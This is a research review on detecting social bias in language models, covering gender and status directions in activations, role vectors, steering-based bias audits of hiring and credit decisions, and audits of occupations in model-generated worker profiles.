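The obvious way to get a gender direction is to subtract the average activations for masculine sentences from those for feminine ones. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, refined this by letting the model's own predictions decide how feminine each sentence is. They gave eight open models sentences containing stereotypically gendered adjectives and asked which gender each sentence described. The disparity score of a prompt $x$ is the probability that the next word is female minus the probability that it is male:

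$$s_x=P_x(\text{female})-P_x(\text{male})$$

Prompts scoring above 0.05 form the female set $F$, those below −0.05 form the male set $M$, and the rest are neutral. The method measures every activation $h_x$ from the average neutral activation $\bar h_0$, and gives more weight to prompts with more extreme scores:

$$v_F=\frac{\sum_{x\in F}s_x\,(h_x-\bar h_0)}{\sum_{x\in F}s_x}$$

It computes $v_M$ in the same way, scales both to length 1 and subtracts. The gender direction is $g=\hat v_F-\hat v_M$.

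A useful direction should track what the model outputs. On new sentences, the projection of the activations onto $g$ (how far they extend along it) correlated with the disparity score at 0.85 to 0.98, depending on the model. For the simple difference in averages, the range was 0.69 to 0.96.

Cyberey and colleagues then removed the gender component by subtracting each activation's projection onto $g$. They measured bias as the root mean square of the disparity scores, so bias is 0 only when every disparity score is 0.

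| Model | Bias before | After, simple difference | After, weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The score measures more than bias. The researchers neutralised the explicit gender terms in only half of the dataset, so part of the score reflects the model correctly identifying that a sentence is about a woman. An intervention that brings the score to zero also makes the model worse at identifying this.

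The direction carried over to other tasks. When Qwen 1.8B filled in pronouns in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient, the projection onto the direction still had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's preference for a female or male pronoun. But most sentences landed on the feminine side of zero, including many where the model preferred "he", so removing the component corrected those too little. Measuring activations relative to their average on the new task largely fixed this. A researcher therefore needs to find the neutral point for a new kind of text before reading a positive projection as feminine.

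An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, took nine gendered word pairs such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's activations over thousands of Wikipedia sentences, and found the main dimension along which the pairs differed. On Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier given only a first name's position on this dimension predicted the name's usual gender correctly 75.2% of the time. Accuracy was 75.5% with the name's whole activation vector and 47.1% with its position along a random direction.

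Stating a person's occupation shifted the internal representation of their name. After a sentence stating that someone was a nurse, the name sat further towards the feminine end, and names shared by men and women shifted most. The link with behaviour was weaker. An and colleagues had the models guess people's occupations from biographies with different names inserted. They compared how strongly the internal gender of a name predicted each occupation with how unequally the model treated male and female names. Across 28 occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.61 on Llama and 0.76 on Mistral. The internal measure missed the bias for nurses and indicated a bias for physicians that did not appear in the guesses.

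### Directions for status and nationality

Status is harder to isolate. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes that read a user's socioeconomic status, education, age and gender from the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. Two models wrote the training conversations by playing users of each kind. The socioeconomic probe supplies a direction for status, and models seem to retain information about class. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), the socioeconomic group a user stated at the start was, at least 99% of the time, still the most probable at the end of the conversation. For gender, the figure fell as low as 69% in one model.

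But people of different status also use different words, at least when a language model plays them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same attributes in the dashboard conversations from wording alone. These predictions scored 0.96 for socioeconomic status, compared with 0.97 for the published probe, and were slightly better than the probe's for education. A "high-status" direction from this data could therefore be a direction for the vocabulary GPT-3.5 uses when playing rich people. If a lawyer vector pointed along it, that might only show that the lawyer uses similar vocabulary.

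A competence direction, such as the one Deas and McKeown read from models' impressions of users, avoids some of this, but it measures competence rather than status. People may see a nurse as highly competent without seeing nursing as a high-status job.

For nationality, *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) computes one vector per country by prompting the model to answer as someone from the country who holds a typical local value, then as someone with the opposite values, and taking the difference. This direction mixes nationality with values, so a role could line up with it by being, for example, religious or individualistic. Naming two countries in otherwise identical prompts would be a cleaner contrast, though the direction might still reflect only the countries' names. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found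 that the early-layer components of Gemma 2 9B that respond to particular countries mostly pick up surface cues such as the country's name. Researchers should therefore take a nationality direction from later layers and check it on text that suggests a country without naming it.

### Comparing a role vector with a social direction

The comparison itself is simple. For each role, compute how far its vector extends along the gender direction:

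$$p_r=\frac{v_r\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of $v_r$ as well would give the cosine. Suppose a researcher does this for four roles, first with the original answers and then with every gendered word in them neutralised. The numbers below are invented.

| Role | Projection, original answers | Difference from mean | Projection, neutralised answers | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
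| nurse | 0.90 | +0.30 | 0.66 | +0.09 |
| librarian | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.63 | +0.06 |
| engineer | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| carpenter | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.47 | −0.10 |

All four projections are positive, including the carpenter's. The zero point may be off, as it was in the pronoun task, or playing any role may move the activations slightly in the feminine direction. Subtracting the mean corrects for both. The result is a ranking, which can show that the model represents the nurse as more feminine than the carpenter, but not that it represents the nurse as a woman.

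Replacing gendered words with neutral ones shrinks the gap between nurse and carpenter from 0.55 to 0.19, so about two thirds of it came from explicit gender in the text. If the remaining third survives the other controls, it could reflect a stereotype in how the model represents the roles themselves.

Cosines in a real comparison would probably look small. For one role on Llama, the shared part made up 84% of the role vector's squared length, so the specific part was only 0.4 times as long as the whole vector. If the specific part had a cosine of 0.3 with the gender direction and the shared part were at right angles to that direction, the whole vector's cosine with it would be 0.12. This is a good reason to remove the shared part before making the comparison.

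Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for a different purpose in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They extracted a vector for the role of user by having a model reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's. They then took its cosine with 20 traits typical of assistants. The cosines were modest, but most were negative, and those for "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative" were among the lowest. They relied on this pattern of signs rather than on any single value, an approach that would also be sensible for gender.

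*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) contains the nearest existing test of occupations. They trained a gender probe on sentences that state a gender, then applied it to 160 sentences that describe professions without stating a gender. Across six models, the probe scored a sentence about a mostly female profession as more feminine than one about a mostly male profession 69% to 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rate was highest for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models with published occupational role vectors. The sentences cover only 16 professions, so these percentages are less certain than 160 sentences would suggest.

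That is decent evidence that Qwen's representation of professions as a topic has a gendered lean, but it doesn't show whether the lean is there when Qwen plays a nurse or an engineer. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did not compare their vectors with gender, status or nationality directions, and none of the other studies here made that comparison for occupations the model plays. Everything needed for the experiment exists for open models, so someone could probably run it fairly cheaply.

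### Gendered words in the answers, and other controls

The most serious confound is that a role vector is an average over text. If the nurse's answers contain "she" and "her" more often than the engineer's, the nurse vector will point in a feminine direction whether or not the model represents the nurse as a woman.

Models use gendered words more often in some roles than in others. Diep counted these words in 12,800 answers from models playing four professionals. At least one appeared in 12.3% of answers overall, 19.5% of the classical musician's and 2.0% of the financial advisor's. Among the musician's answers, those with only masculine words outnumbered those with only feminine words by nearly two to one. This may be because so many famous composers were men, which alone might make a musician vector look masculine.

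Lu and colleagues took answers that the chat version of Gemma 2 27B had written in various roles and ran them through the base model. For every role, the vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity above 0.99. This fits the idea that post-training leaves role representations largely intact. It also suggests that role vectors depend heavily on the text, since a model can produce nearly the same vector by reading a role's answers as by writing them.

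Discarding every answer that contains a gendered word can leave too few answers to extract a role reliably. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had this problem when they rebuilt their vectors without the answers in which Llama named its own role ("As a corporate M&A lawyer"), about a quarter of the total. Some athlete extractions had only one to five answers to outside questions left, and at one setting the lowest cosine between extractions of the same role fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Another option, which keeps every answer, is to swap the gendered words in each one, run both versions through the model and average the results, much as An and colleagues did with their Wikipedia sentences.

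But some of those words may be what the researcher is looking for. If the model is playing a nurse and mentions "my husband", that is some evidence about the character, whereas "her" in "check her blood pressure" describes a patient. A careful study would sort the words by whom they describe and report the projection with and without each kind.

The role prompt and the questions should contain no pronouns, gendered names or family terms. Because the word "nurse" alone may affect the activations, the researcher also needs a control prompt in which someone merely mentions a nurse.

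Random directions are too easy a baseline for judging whether a projection is larger than chance, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. In Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584-dimensional space, the cosine between two random vectors is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so almost any real cosine will look large by comparison. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) makes the same point about its own data. Its empathy directions accounted for 2.6% to 3.1% of the average shift that personas caused, above the level for random directions, but the paper treats that level only as a rough guide to scale. A fairer comparison would run the gender method on pairs of unrelated words and see how often the resulting directions separate nurses from carpenters as well as the gender direction does.

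To check that a lean doesn't come from a few topics, the researcher can build the vectors from half the questions and repeat the comparison on the held-out half. Comparing questions inside and outside the role's field also helps separate the effect of the role from that of the topic. The topic is the more likely cause if the nurse looks feminine only when discussing patients, while the role is more likely if the lean also appears when the nurse discusses tax law.

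Researchers can use workforce data to check whether the ranking of roles follows the share of women in each job. In the United States, women made up 47.1% of all employed people in 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* found no published share for models, florists or cheerleaders, and a researcher studying mergers lawyers would probably need to use the figure for all lawyers. Six roles are also too few for a convincing correlation. The 275 roles in the Assistant Axis study would provide a larger sample, although many of them aren't occupations.

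### What a probe or a cosine cannot establish

A probe can succeed without revealing much about the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels reflects its own capacity to learn rather than what the model represents. Another check, used in *How High Is 0.6?*, is to measure what wording alone can predict.

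Failure can be just as uninformative. When every sentence stated a gender, Hai and Li's probes separated men from women perfectly in all six models. When only 30% did, the same kind of probe on the same models ranked a random pair correctly just 67% to 72% of the time. Simple arithmetic explains most of the drop. If a share $\alpha$ of the texts contains a marker and the rest contain no information, the probe has to guess whenever neither text in a pair has one. Its best possible score is then about

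$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2,$$

which is 75.5% for $\alpha=0.3$. With 300 texts, Hai and Li calculate that at least 5% or 6% must contain a marker before the probe can reliably detect anything. In a sample of 300 answers from Diep's financial advisor, only about six would contain a gendered word. Finding no gender there would mean that the sample was too small, not that the role was neutral.

A cosine near zero doesn't rule out an effect on behaviour either. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts. None of these vectors had an absolute cosine above 0.17 with a direction built specifically for sycophancy. Yet on average the three critical roles achieved 68% of that direction's effect on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B. The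 Qwen result is weaker evidence because random vectors also reduced sycophancy in that model. But the Gemma result shows that a nurse vector could be almost at right angles to the gender direction and still change how gendered the answers are.

Finding gender in the nurse vector doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe can detect gender in "nurse" because the word often appears near "she" in the training text, even if the model doesn't use that information when it plays a nurse explaining how to treat a burn. Removing the gendered component and checking whether the answers change isn't conclusive either, because an intervention can act through a pathway that the model does not normally use, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues point out, citing earlier work.

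## Testing whether a model's picture of an expert affects its decisions

A model can represent a social association without acting on it, so a study of bias has to test the representation and the behaviour separately. In August 2026, Fuentes and Mueller tested whether gender, race or income shifts a model's picture of how expert a person is, and whether shifting that picture changes the model's answers and hiring recommendations. They used the chat versions of three small open models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

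### The expertise vector and the causal graph

The expertise vector, introduced earlier, is the average activation for sentences in which a user sounds like an expert minus the average for sentences in which the user sounds like a novice. None of the sentences mentions a profession. For each new prompt, the researchers project the last token's activation in a middle layer onto this vector to get an expertise score, $E$. A higher $E$ should mean that the model represents the person as more expert.

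Fuentes and Mueller then drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow wherever one thing may influence another. Arrows run from the facts a user states to the expertise score and to the answer. Profession, education and being an adult rather than a child should affect the score, but gender, race and income should not once profession and education are fixed. They count any influence of gender, race or income as bias, whether it appears in the expertise score or only in the answer.

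Holding profession and education fixed matters when testing the effect of income. Some of the prompts specify only that the user has a low income, and because income is correlated with schooling, a careful reader might draw a weak inference about the user's education. A model that did so would still be applying a generalisation about a group to an individual, but this would be a different kind of error from rating two equally qualified developers differently.

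The researchers measured the reading level of the answers by averaging two standard formulas. The Flesch–Kincaid grade estimates how many years of American schooling a text requires. For a text that averages $s$ words per sentence and $y$ syllables per word, it is $0.39s+11.8y-15.59$. The Dale–Chall score depends on sentence length and the percentage of words that are not on a list of words ten-year-olds know. To check the combined measure, the researchers scored 64 texts used by teachers of English, each in three versions. The average score rose from 8.80 for the elementary version to 9.99 for the intermediate and 10.69 for the advanced.

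### Questions from twenty professions

GPT-5 wrote 100 work questions for each of 20 common American occupations. The questions ranged from ones an apprentice might ask to ones someone with 20 years of experience might ask. The researchers added a line about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman", with or without a profession. Each model answered every question five times, which gave 10,000 answers for each group.

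The vector reflected the facts that should matter. In nearly every profession, expertise scores were higher when the user worked in the relevant field. Adults scored higher than children in all three models, and college graduates scored higher than people without a degree in two of them. Adding the vector during generation raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting it lowered the reading level. The size of both effects varied with the occupation.

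Of the three irrelevant attributes, only income clearly affected the answers, and high-income users got harder text in most professions. The base models showed no systematic income gap, so it seems to have come from post-training. Race had a small effect on reading level, and Asian users got slightly harder text. Gender had no significant effect.

Fuentes and Mueller report in the text that race and gender affected the expertise scores, and they conclude that behavioural tests miss biases the model still represents. But one figure plots both expertise scores and reading levels, and its caption reports no significant differences by gender or race. The caption agrees with the text if it refers only to reading levels, but it contradicts one of the paper's main claims if it covers both plots.

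The appendices support a narrower version of that claim, that a demographic label can move the representation. They don't show that these models consistently represent women or Black users as less expert. They report gaps in expertise scores within particular professions and between combinations of race and gender, but the direction of the gaps varies by model and profession. With 20 professions and several pairs of groups to compare, a few gaps would look significant by chance. The gaps also don't follow the usual stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B's highest scores were for Black and Hispanic women, and its scores for white men were considerably lower.

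According to the main text, Gemma-2-9B gave low-income users high expertise scores but simpler answers. Adding the expertise vector makes the model's answers harder to read, so if the income label had worked mainly through that vector, low-income users would have received harder text. The label probably affected the answers in some other way.

### Hiring from 111 résumés

For the hiring task, Fuentes and Mueller adapted a test by Karvonen and Marks. They took 111 résumés for an IT job and varied the name on each one to suggest, in turn, a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. The model had to say "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the candidate should be hired.

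They built a second vector specifically for hiring. It is the difference between a model's activations on a résumé that suits the job and its activations on one from an unrelated field. The table gives the share of candidates each model recommended.

| Model | Vector | Vector added | No steering | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | expertise | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | hiring | 50.7% | 48.9% | 39.4% |
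| Gemma-2-9B | expertise | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | hiring | 81.1% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | expertise | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | hiring | 100.0% | 95.3% | 2.7% |

Subtracting either vector lowered the hiring rate in every model. Adding the expertise vector had a large effect only in Gemma-2-2B. Llama's hiring rate had little room to rise, but Gemma-2-9B's had plenty of room and didn't change.

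The expertise vector's effect on hiring is notable because the vector came from sentences about a user, while the résumés describe someone else. The hiring vector is weaker evidence. The researchers chose the layer and position where it most favoured "Yes" on 20 of the IT prompts, so some effect was to be expected.

It's also doubtful that the effect is specific to expertise. The expertise vector points in much the same direction as vectors for qualities such as leadership and collaboration, but not the vector for experience. On Llama, adding a collaboration vector raised the hiring rate to 100%, and subtracting it cut the rate to 85.4%. These vectors may all encode a generally favourable impression of a worker. The study doesn't report the effect of a random vector of the same size.

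The names made very little difference. In Gemma-2-2B, the four hiring rates ranged from 46.8% to 50.5%, a difference of four résumés out of 111. The largest gap was also four résumés in Gemma-2-9B, and it was one résumé in Llama. None of these gaps was statistically significant. But the 95% interval around each Gemma-2-2B rate extends about nine percentage points either way, so the experiment would not have detected a small bias.

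Here too, the body of the paper is inconsistent with its appendix. In the body, the researchers write that the internal signals behind hiring differ between demographic groups, but in the appendix they report no significant differences in expertise scores by race or gender for either vector. The appendix should take precedence because it gives the numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, the groups' average scores range only from 34.91 to 35.07. White men had the highest average and white women the lowest, yet the model recommended one more white woman than white man.

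### Possible and actual influence

Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but not that the direction normally carries the effect of a person's gender or race. Showing this requires evidence that a gender or race label moves the representation along that direction in ordinary use, and that this movement changes the behaviour.

Steering along the expertise direction can change Llama's hiring decisions, but differences along that direction don't explain the decisions it made without steering. Subtracting the expertise vector cut its hiring rate by more than half. Without steering, though, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted (0.17 against 0.16). Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork.

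The steering strength is part of the problem. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations on expert and novice sentences. The researchers chose a strength of 5 for Gemma-2-2B, which moves the activations five times that distance. If the effect were proportional, moving a candidate from novice to expert would raise the hiring rate by about 5 percentage points. A name that moved the candidate a tenth of that distance would raise it by half a point, or less than one résumé in 111.

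A better test would use only the movement that the label itself causes. Suppose $Y(\text{man},E_{\text{woman}})$ is the model's decision when it reads a man's résumé but the experimenter sets its expertise score to what it would have been with a woman's name. The influence that passes through the expertise score is then

$$Y(\text{man},E_{\text{woman}})-Y(\text{man},E_{\text{man}}).$$

The experimenter should also run the reverse test, giving the model the woman's résumé while holding the score at the man's value. If the gap between men and women disappears, it probably came through the score. If the gap remains, most of the effect came through something else.

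*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a test. The researchers trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of several open chatbots. The gender probe, trained on synthetic conversations, was right 89.5% of the time on comments by real Reddit users. The researchers then edited the models' representation of the user and had the models respond to 120 requests. The edits had the same effects as stating the information in the prompt, and the models suggested more expensive items as the user's represented socioeconomic status increased.

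The edits led to the same answer as the prompt, which is good evidence that they changed something meaningful. But the model could still be reaching that answer through a different process in each case. Stating the user's status in the prompt while holding the internal representation fixed would help settle this.

The biography experiment by An and colleagues used ordinary variation between names instead of steering the model. Llama 3.1 8B recognised pastors more often when the name was masculine, and its probability for "pastor" rose with how masculine the name was on the model's internal gender direction (a correlation of 0.65). The model recognised nurses much better with feminine names (a correlation of 0.66), but a name's position on the gender direction hardly predicted the probability of "nurse" (0.12). Either the direction misses part of how the model represents gender, or the bias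 towards female nurses mostly arises in another way.

A model's unprompted guesses about its users are harder to trace. *DAIQ* compared each model's answer to a neutral question with its answers when the prompt gave the user's gender. The neutral answer tended to be slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For questions where GPT-4.1 Mini guessed a man, the average distance was 0.93 to the male version and 0.96 to the female one. The guess may have shaped the neutral answer, but the same pattern would appear without any hidden guess if stating an unexpected gender prompts the model to add remarks about it.

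### Shifting gender and race inside the model

In January 2026, a method appeared that makes internal changes of this kind into a bias audit. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, remove explicit gender or race from a prompt and vary it inside the model instead. They first cancel whatever the activation $h$ already contains along the direction, then add a chosen amount:

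$$h'=h-\rho\,\hat v+\lambda v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\rho$ is how far the activation is from a neutral point along that direction, and $\lambda$ runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For gender, −1 is masculine and 1 is feminine; for race, −1 is white and 1 is Black. The researchers scale $v$ to the range they observe on validation texts, which should make extreme changes to the activation less likely than adding a fixed multiple of a vector would. The bias score is the slope of the line relating the model's decisions to $\lambda$.

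The audit covered four simulated decisions: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some specialised in law, finance or medicine. The models showed little bias in admissions or diagnosis under either internal or ordinary testing, so the method does not find bias everywhere.

Credit scoring is the most convincing case because Cyberey and colleagues checked it against ordinary prompts. They gave the model 1,000 applicant profiles and asked whether each person was a good or bad credit risk. One version of the prompt stated the applicant's gender, and another instead gave a first name, chosen by the percentage of American babies with that name who are girls. Negative scores mean that the model rated women as bad risks less often than men.

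| Model | Gender stated | Most gendered names | Gender shifted inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

(The paper prints two different values for Qwen with gender stated.)

For Llama, the internal test suggested a bias in favour of women and tests with names confirmed this, but stating the gender made almost no difference. For the finance model, stating the gender produced a bias in the opposite direction from the one found with names and the internal test. A developer who tried only the words "male" and "female" would have missed the pattern in both models.

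The sizes of the effects are less reliable than their directions. The internal score is the change for one unit of $\lambda$, which is only half the full range from masculine to feminine. The result for names also depends heavily on the most extreme ones. When the researchers included all names that were at most 10% or at least 90% female, Llama's gap shrank from 4.26 to 1.26. Those names are still strongly gendered, so the most extreme names may differ from the others in some way besides gender, such as how common they are.

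Any internal edit might disturb other information. To check for this, Cyberey and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in the credit decisions came from each non-gender variable, such as credit history. Shifting gender inside the model changed these shares by at most 0.01 for the five most important variables, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

The trial results have no comparable support. The trials use a version of Hofmann and colleagues' conviction task, with one short text in either African American Language or White Mainstream English as the only evidence. Positive scores in the table mean more convictions for Black defendants or for texts in African American Language.

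| Model | Dialect varied | Race stated | Race shifted inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 |

In the three general-purpose models, neither ordinary test found harsher treatment of Black defendants, but the internal test did. When Cyberey and colleagues repeated the internal test with a race vector from other texts, the effect went in the same direction every time, although the score for Saul-7B, a legal model, fell from 19.66 to 4.62. This consistency suggests that the vectors capture something stable, but it doesn't show that any real defendant's words would move the model that way. There is therefore some evidence of actual influence on credit decisions, but only of possible influence on convictions.

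### Impressions of warmth and competence

A model can form impressions of a person beyond their expertise. In October 2025, Deas and McKeown published probes for warmth and competence, the two dimensions of the stereotype content model. They had each of three small open language models write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They used 131 traits related to warmth and 104 related to competence, and obtained about 275,000 messages per model. They then trained probes to recover the traits from each model's activations as it read the messages back.

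The best probes were right about 80% to 90% of the time for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. Each model wrote the messages used to train its probes, so the probes might have learned patterns that people wouldn't recognize as warmth or competence. To check this, four annotators judged pairs of messages that differed in one trait. Their choices matched the intended traits with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

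Deas and McKeown then applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations and looked at the models' replies. Users who scored as more competent got fewer hedging words and similar vague terms. The regression coefficients imply that a user whom the probe rated as certainly competent would get between 31% and 50% as many of these words as one it rated as certainly incompetent, depending on the model. Users with higher warmth and competence scores also got better replies, as rated by a larger Llama model.

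These results are correlations, and the researchers did not steer the representations. A message that makes its writer seem incompetent is often also vague or confusing, which makes it harder to answer well. The regressions controlled for the lengths of the message and the reply, but not for how clear or difficult the request was.

On a sample of tweets, the more closely the text resembled African American Language, the lower Llama 3.1 8B's competence score was (a correlation of −0.52). This correlation and the hedging result don't establish that speakers of the dialect get more hesitant answers, because the link between competence scores and hedging could come entirely from other differences between messages. A direct test would be to ask the same questions in both dialects, compare the replies, and then repeat the comparison with the competence score held fixed.

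### From the people a model judges to its own character

All of these studies concern the model's picture of someone else: a user, an applicant, a borrower or a defendant. A model could rate a low-income user as less expert without its own manner reflecting any social status.

The experiment with professional questions may bear more directly on the model's own character than Fuentes and Mueller intended. They interpret harder text as a sign that the model is treating its reader as an expert. But they derive the vector from first-person sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and add it while the model is writing, so it could instead make the model write as an expert. Reading level can't distinguish these two effects. One could check whether the steered answers skip explanations that an expert reader wouldn't need, or whether they claim more authority for the writer.

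Reaching the model's character requires an intervention on the representation of the role it is playing. Suppose the model is playing a nurse, and its average position along a gender direction $\hat g$ (scaled to length 1) is $p_{\text{nurse}}$. When it plays an engineer, the position is $p_{\text{engineer}}$. The experimenter can move the nurse to the engineer's position along that direction and leave everything else alone:

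$$h'=h+(p_{\text{engineer}}-p_{\text{nurse}})\,\hat g$$

This keeps the shift within the range that occurs when the model changes roles. If the nurse then became more assertive or less comforting, and equally large shifts along unrelated directions did not have this effect, the gendered component would probably be part of how the model plays a nurse. The experimenter could then apply the same shift when the model has no role. A similar change in the default assistant's manner would show that its character is sensitive to that component. To show that the assistant inherited the component from human roles, the experimenter would also have to find it in the base model and trace it through post-training.

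## Auditing what a model writes when it is given a role

Like the Word Association Test, an output audit uses only the text a model writes, so it also works on commercial models. Studies of roles use two designs. In an invention audit, the researcher asks the model to make up a person with a particular job, then records the person's gender, race or class. In a role-playing audit, the researcher tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person and measures how its answers change. Most of the evidence on gender and occupation comes from invention audits, so it concerns the people a model describes rather than the characters it plays.

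### Inventing a worker

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million profiles of workers in 41 occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. The prompt was "Generate a profile for:" followed by an occupation and "in the United States". Each model wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek, which wrote 1,000. Each request started a new conversation and used the model's default temperature (the setting for how randomly it chooses each word). The profiles had required fields for name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography, so the researchers didn't need a classifier to infer gender.

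They compared the profiles with American labour statistics for 2023 by calculating the difference in percentage points for each occupation. They also fitted a logistic regression across all the occupations, which measures any overall shift towards or away from a group separately from any exaggeration of the differences between occupations.

Most of the models barely varied gender within an occupation. In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, while GPT-4 gave the same gender to 99% of profiles and Gemini to 89%. On average, the models somewhat overrepresented women, most of all in high-status professions such as engineer, software developer and biologist. They overrepresented men most among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one,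 and in 20 of those a mostly male job became mostly female.

Chefs are the clearest case. Women make up 23% of American chefs, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs each model invented. Every model therefore overrepresented women relative to both the workforce and an even split. The choice of baseline would matter for a model that made 40% of its chefs women, which is 17 points above the workforce share but 10 points below an even split. More data wouldn't settle which baseline to use, and with 10,000 profiles, the sampling error on a figure like 59% is already only about one point.

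The distortions by race were larger. Averaged over models and occupations, the share of White workers was 31 points below the labour statistics and the share of Black workers 9 points below, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points above and that of Asian workers 12 points above. Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, and the Asian share of Mistral's biologists was 87 points too high. Some of the shortfall of White workers probably comes from the labels, because the official figures count many people as both Hispanic and White, while the models gave fewer than 1% of profiles more than one label. The labels explain much less of the shortfall of Black workers, who were almost absent from many occupations.

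In the occupations with official figures for both sexes, men typically earn $7,592 a year more than women, but three of the four models gave men and women in the same job identical typical salaries. So a model can associate a job with one gender without assigning lower pay to the women in it.

Gadhia and colleagues found something similar when they scored how favourably OLMo 3's stories portrayed each worker socially. The scores depended mainly on the worker's job and education. Teachers scored 2.15 standard deviations above mechanics, and a university degree added 0.54. In the base model, women scored 0.20 higher than men.

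### When an average hides opposite errors

The regression in *Generating the Modal Worker* appears to contradict the plain averages. Pooled over the four models, it puts women 6.1 percentage points below their real share in the median occupation. Taken separately, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral put women 7 to 11 points above their real share, and only Gemini puts them below it, by 7.6 points. Yet Gemini had more reversals than any other model. Women made up 78% of its engineers, compared with 15% in reality, and 85% of its software developers, compared with 20%.

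The method probably explains this. The main results come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations with an outsized influence on the fitted curve. The appendix also gives the coefficients of an ordinary regression. For Gemini, these imply that women make up about 37% of the profiles in the median occupation, slightly more than the real 36%, whereas the robust regression implies 28%. Discounting outliers makes sense when they are mistakes in the data, but some of these outliers may be the reversals that the audit was meant to find.

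An average across occupations can also look fair when the figure for every occupation is wrong. If a model makes all the workers women in a job that is 85% female, and none of them women in a job that is 15% female, the two errors cancel. The regression slope reveals such errors, and it showed that all four models exaggerated gender differences somewhat, though Gemini did so very little.

### How a stereotype can persist when a majority reverses

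In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story whose main character had a given job. They collected 75 stories for each of 106 occupations and inferred gender from the character's name. Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. But when the researchers ranked the jobs from most to least male, every model's ranking was closer to people's ratings of how masculine each job seems than to the labour statistics. The gap was small for GPT-4o (a rank correlation of 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the statistics) and larger for Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.46 and 0.34).

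Post-training can raise the share of women in every job without changing the order of the jobs. For example, a base model might make 1% of its carpenters, 40% of its chefs and 95% of its nurses women. Gadhia and colleagues estimated that the whole of post-training multiplied the odds of a woman by 3.14 in OLMo 3. If the same increase applied to every job in this example, the shares would become 3%, 68% and 98%. Most chefs would now be women, but the order of the jobs would be the same and there would still be hardly any female carpenters.

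That can't be the full explanation for every model. The odds that an engineer is female are twenty times as high in Gemini's output as in reality, while the four models together shifted manual jobs toward men. The regression on OLMo 3 also fits a single shift per training stage to all the occupations, so it assumes the pattern in my example's arithmetic rather than testing it.

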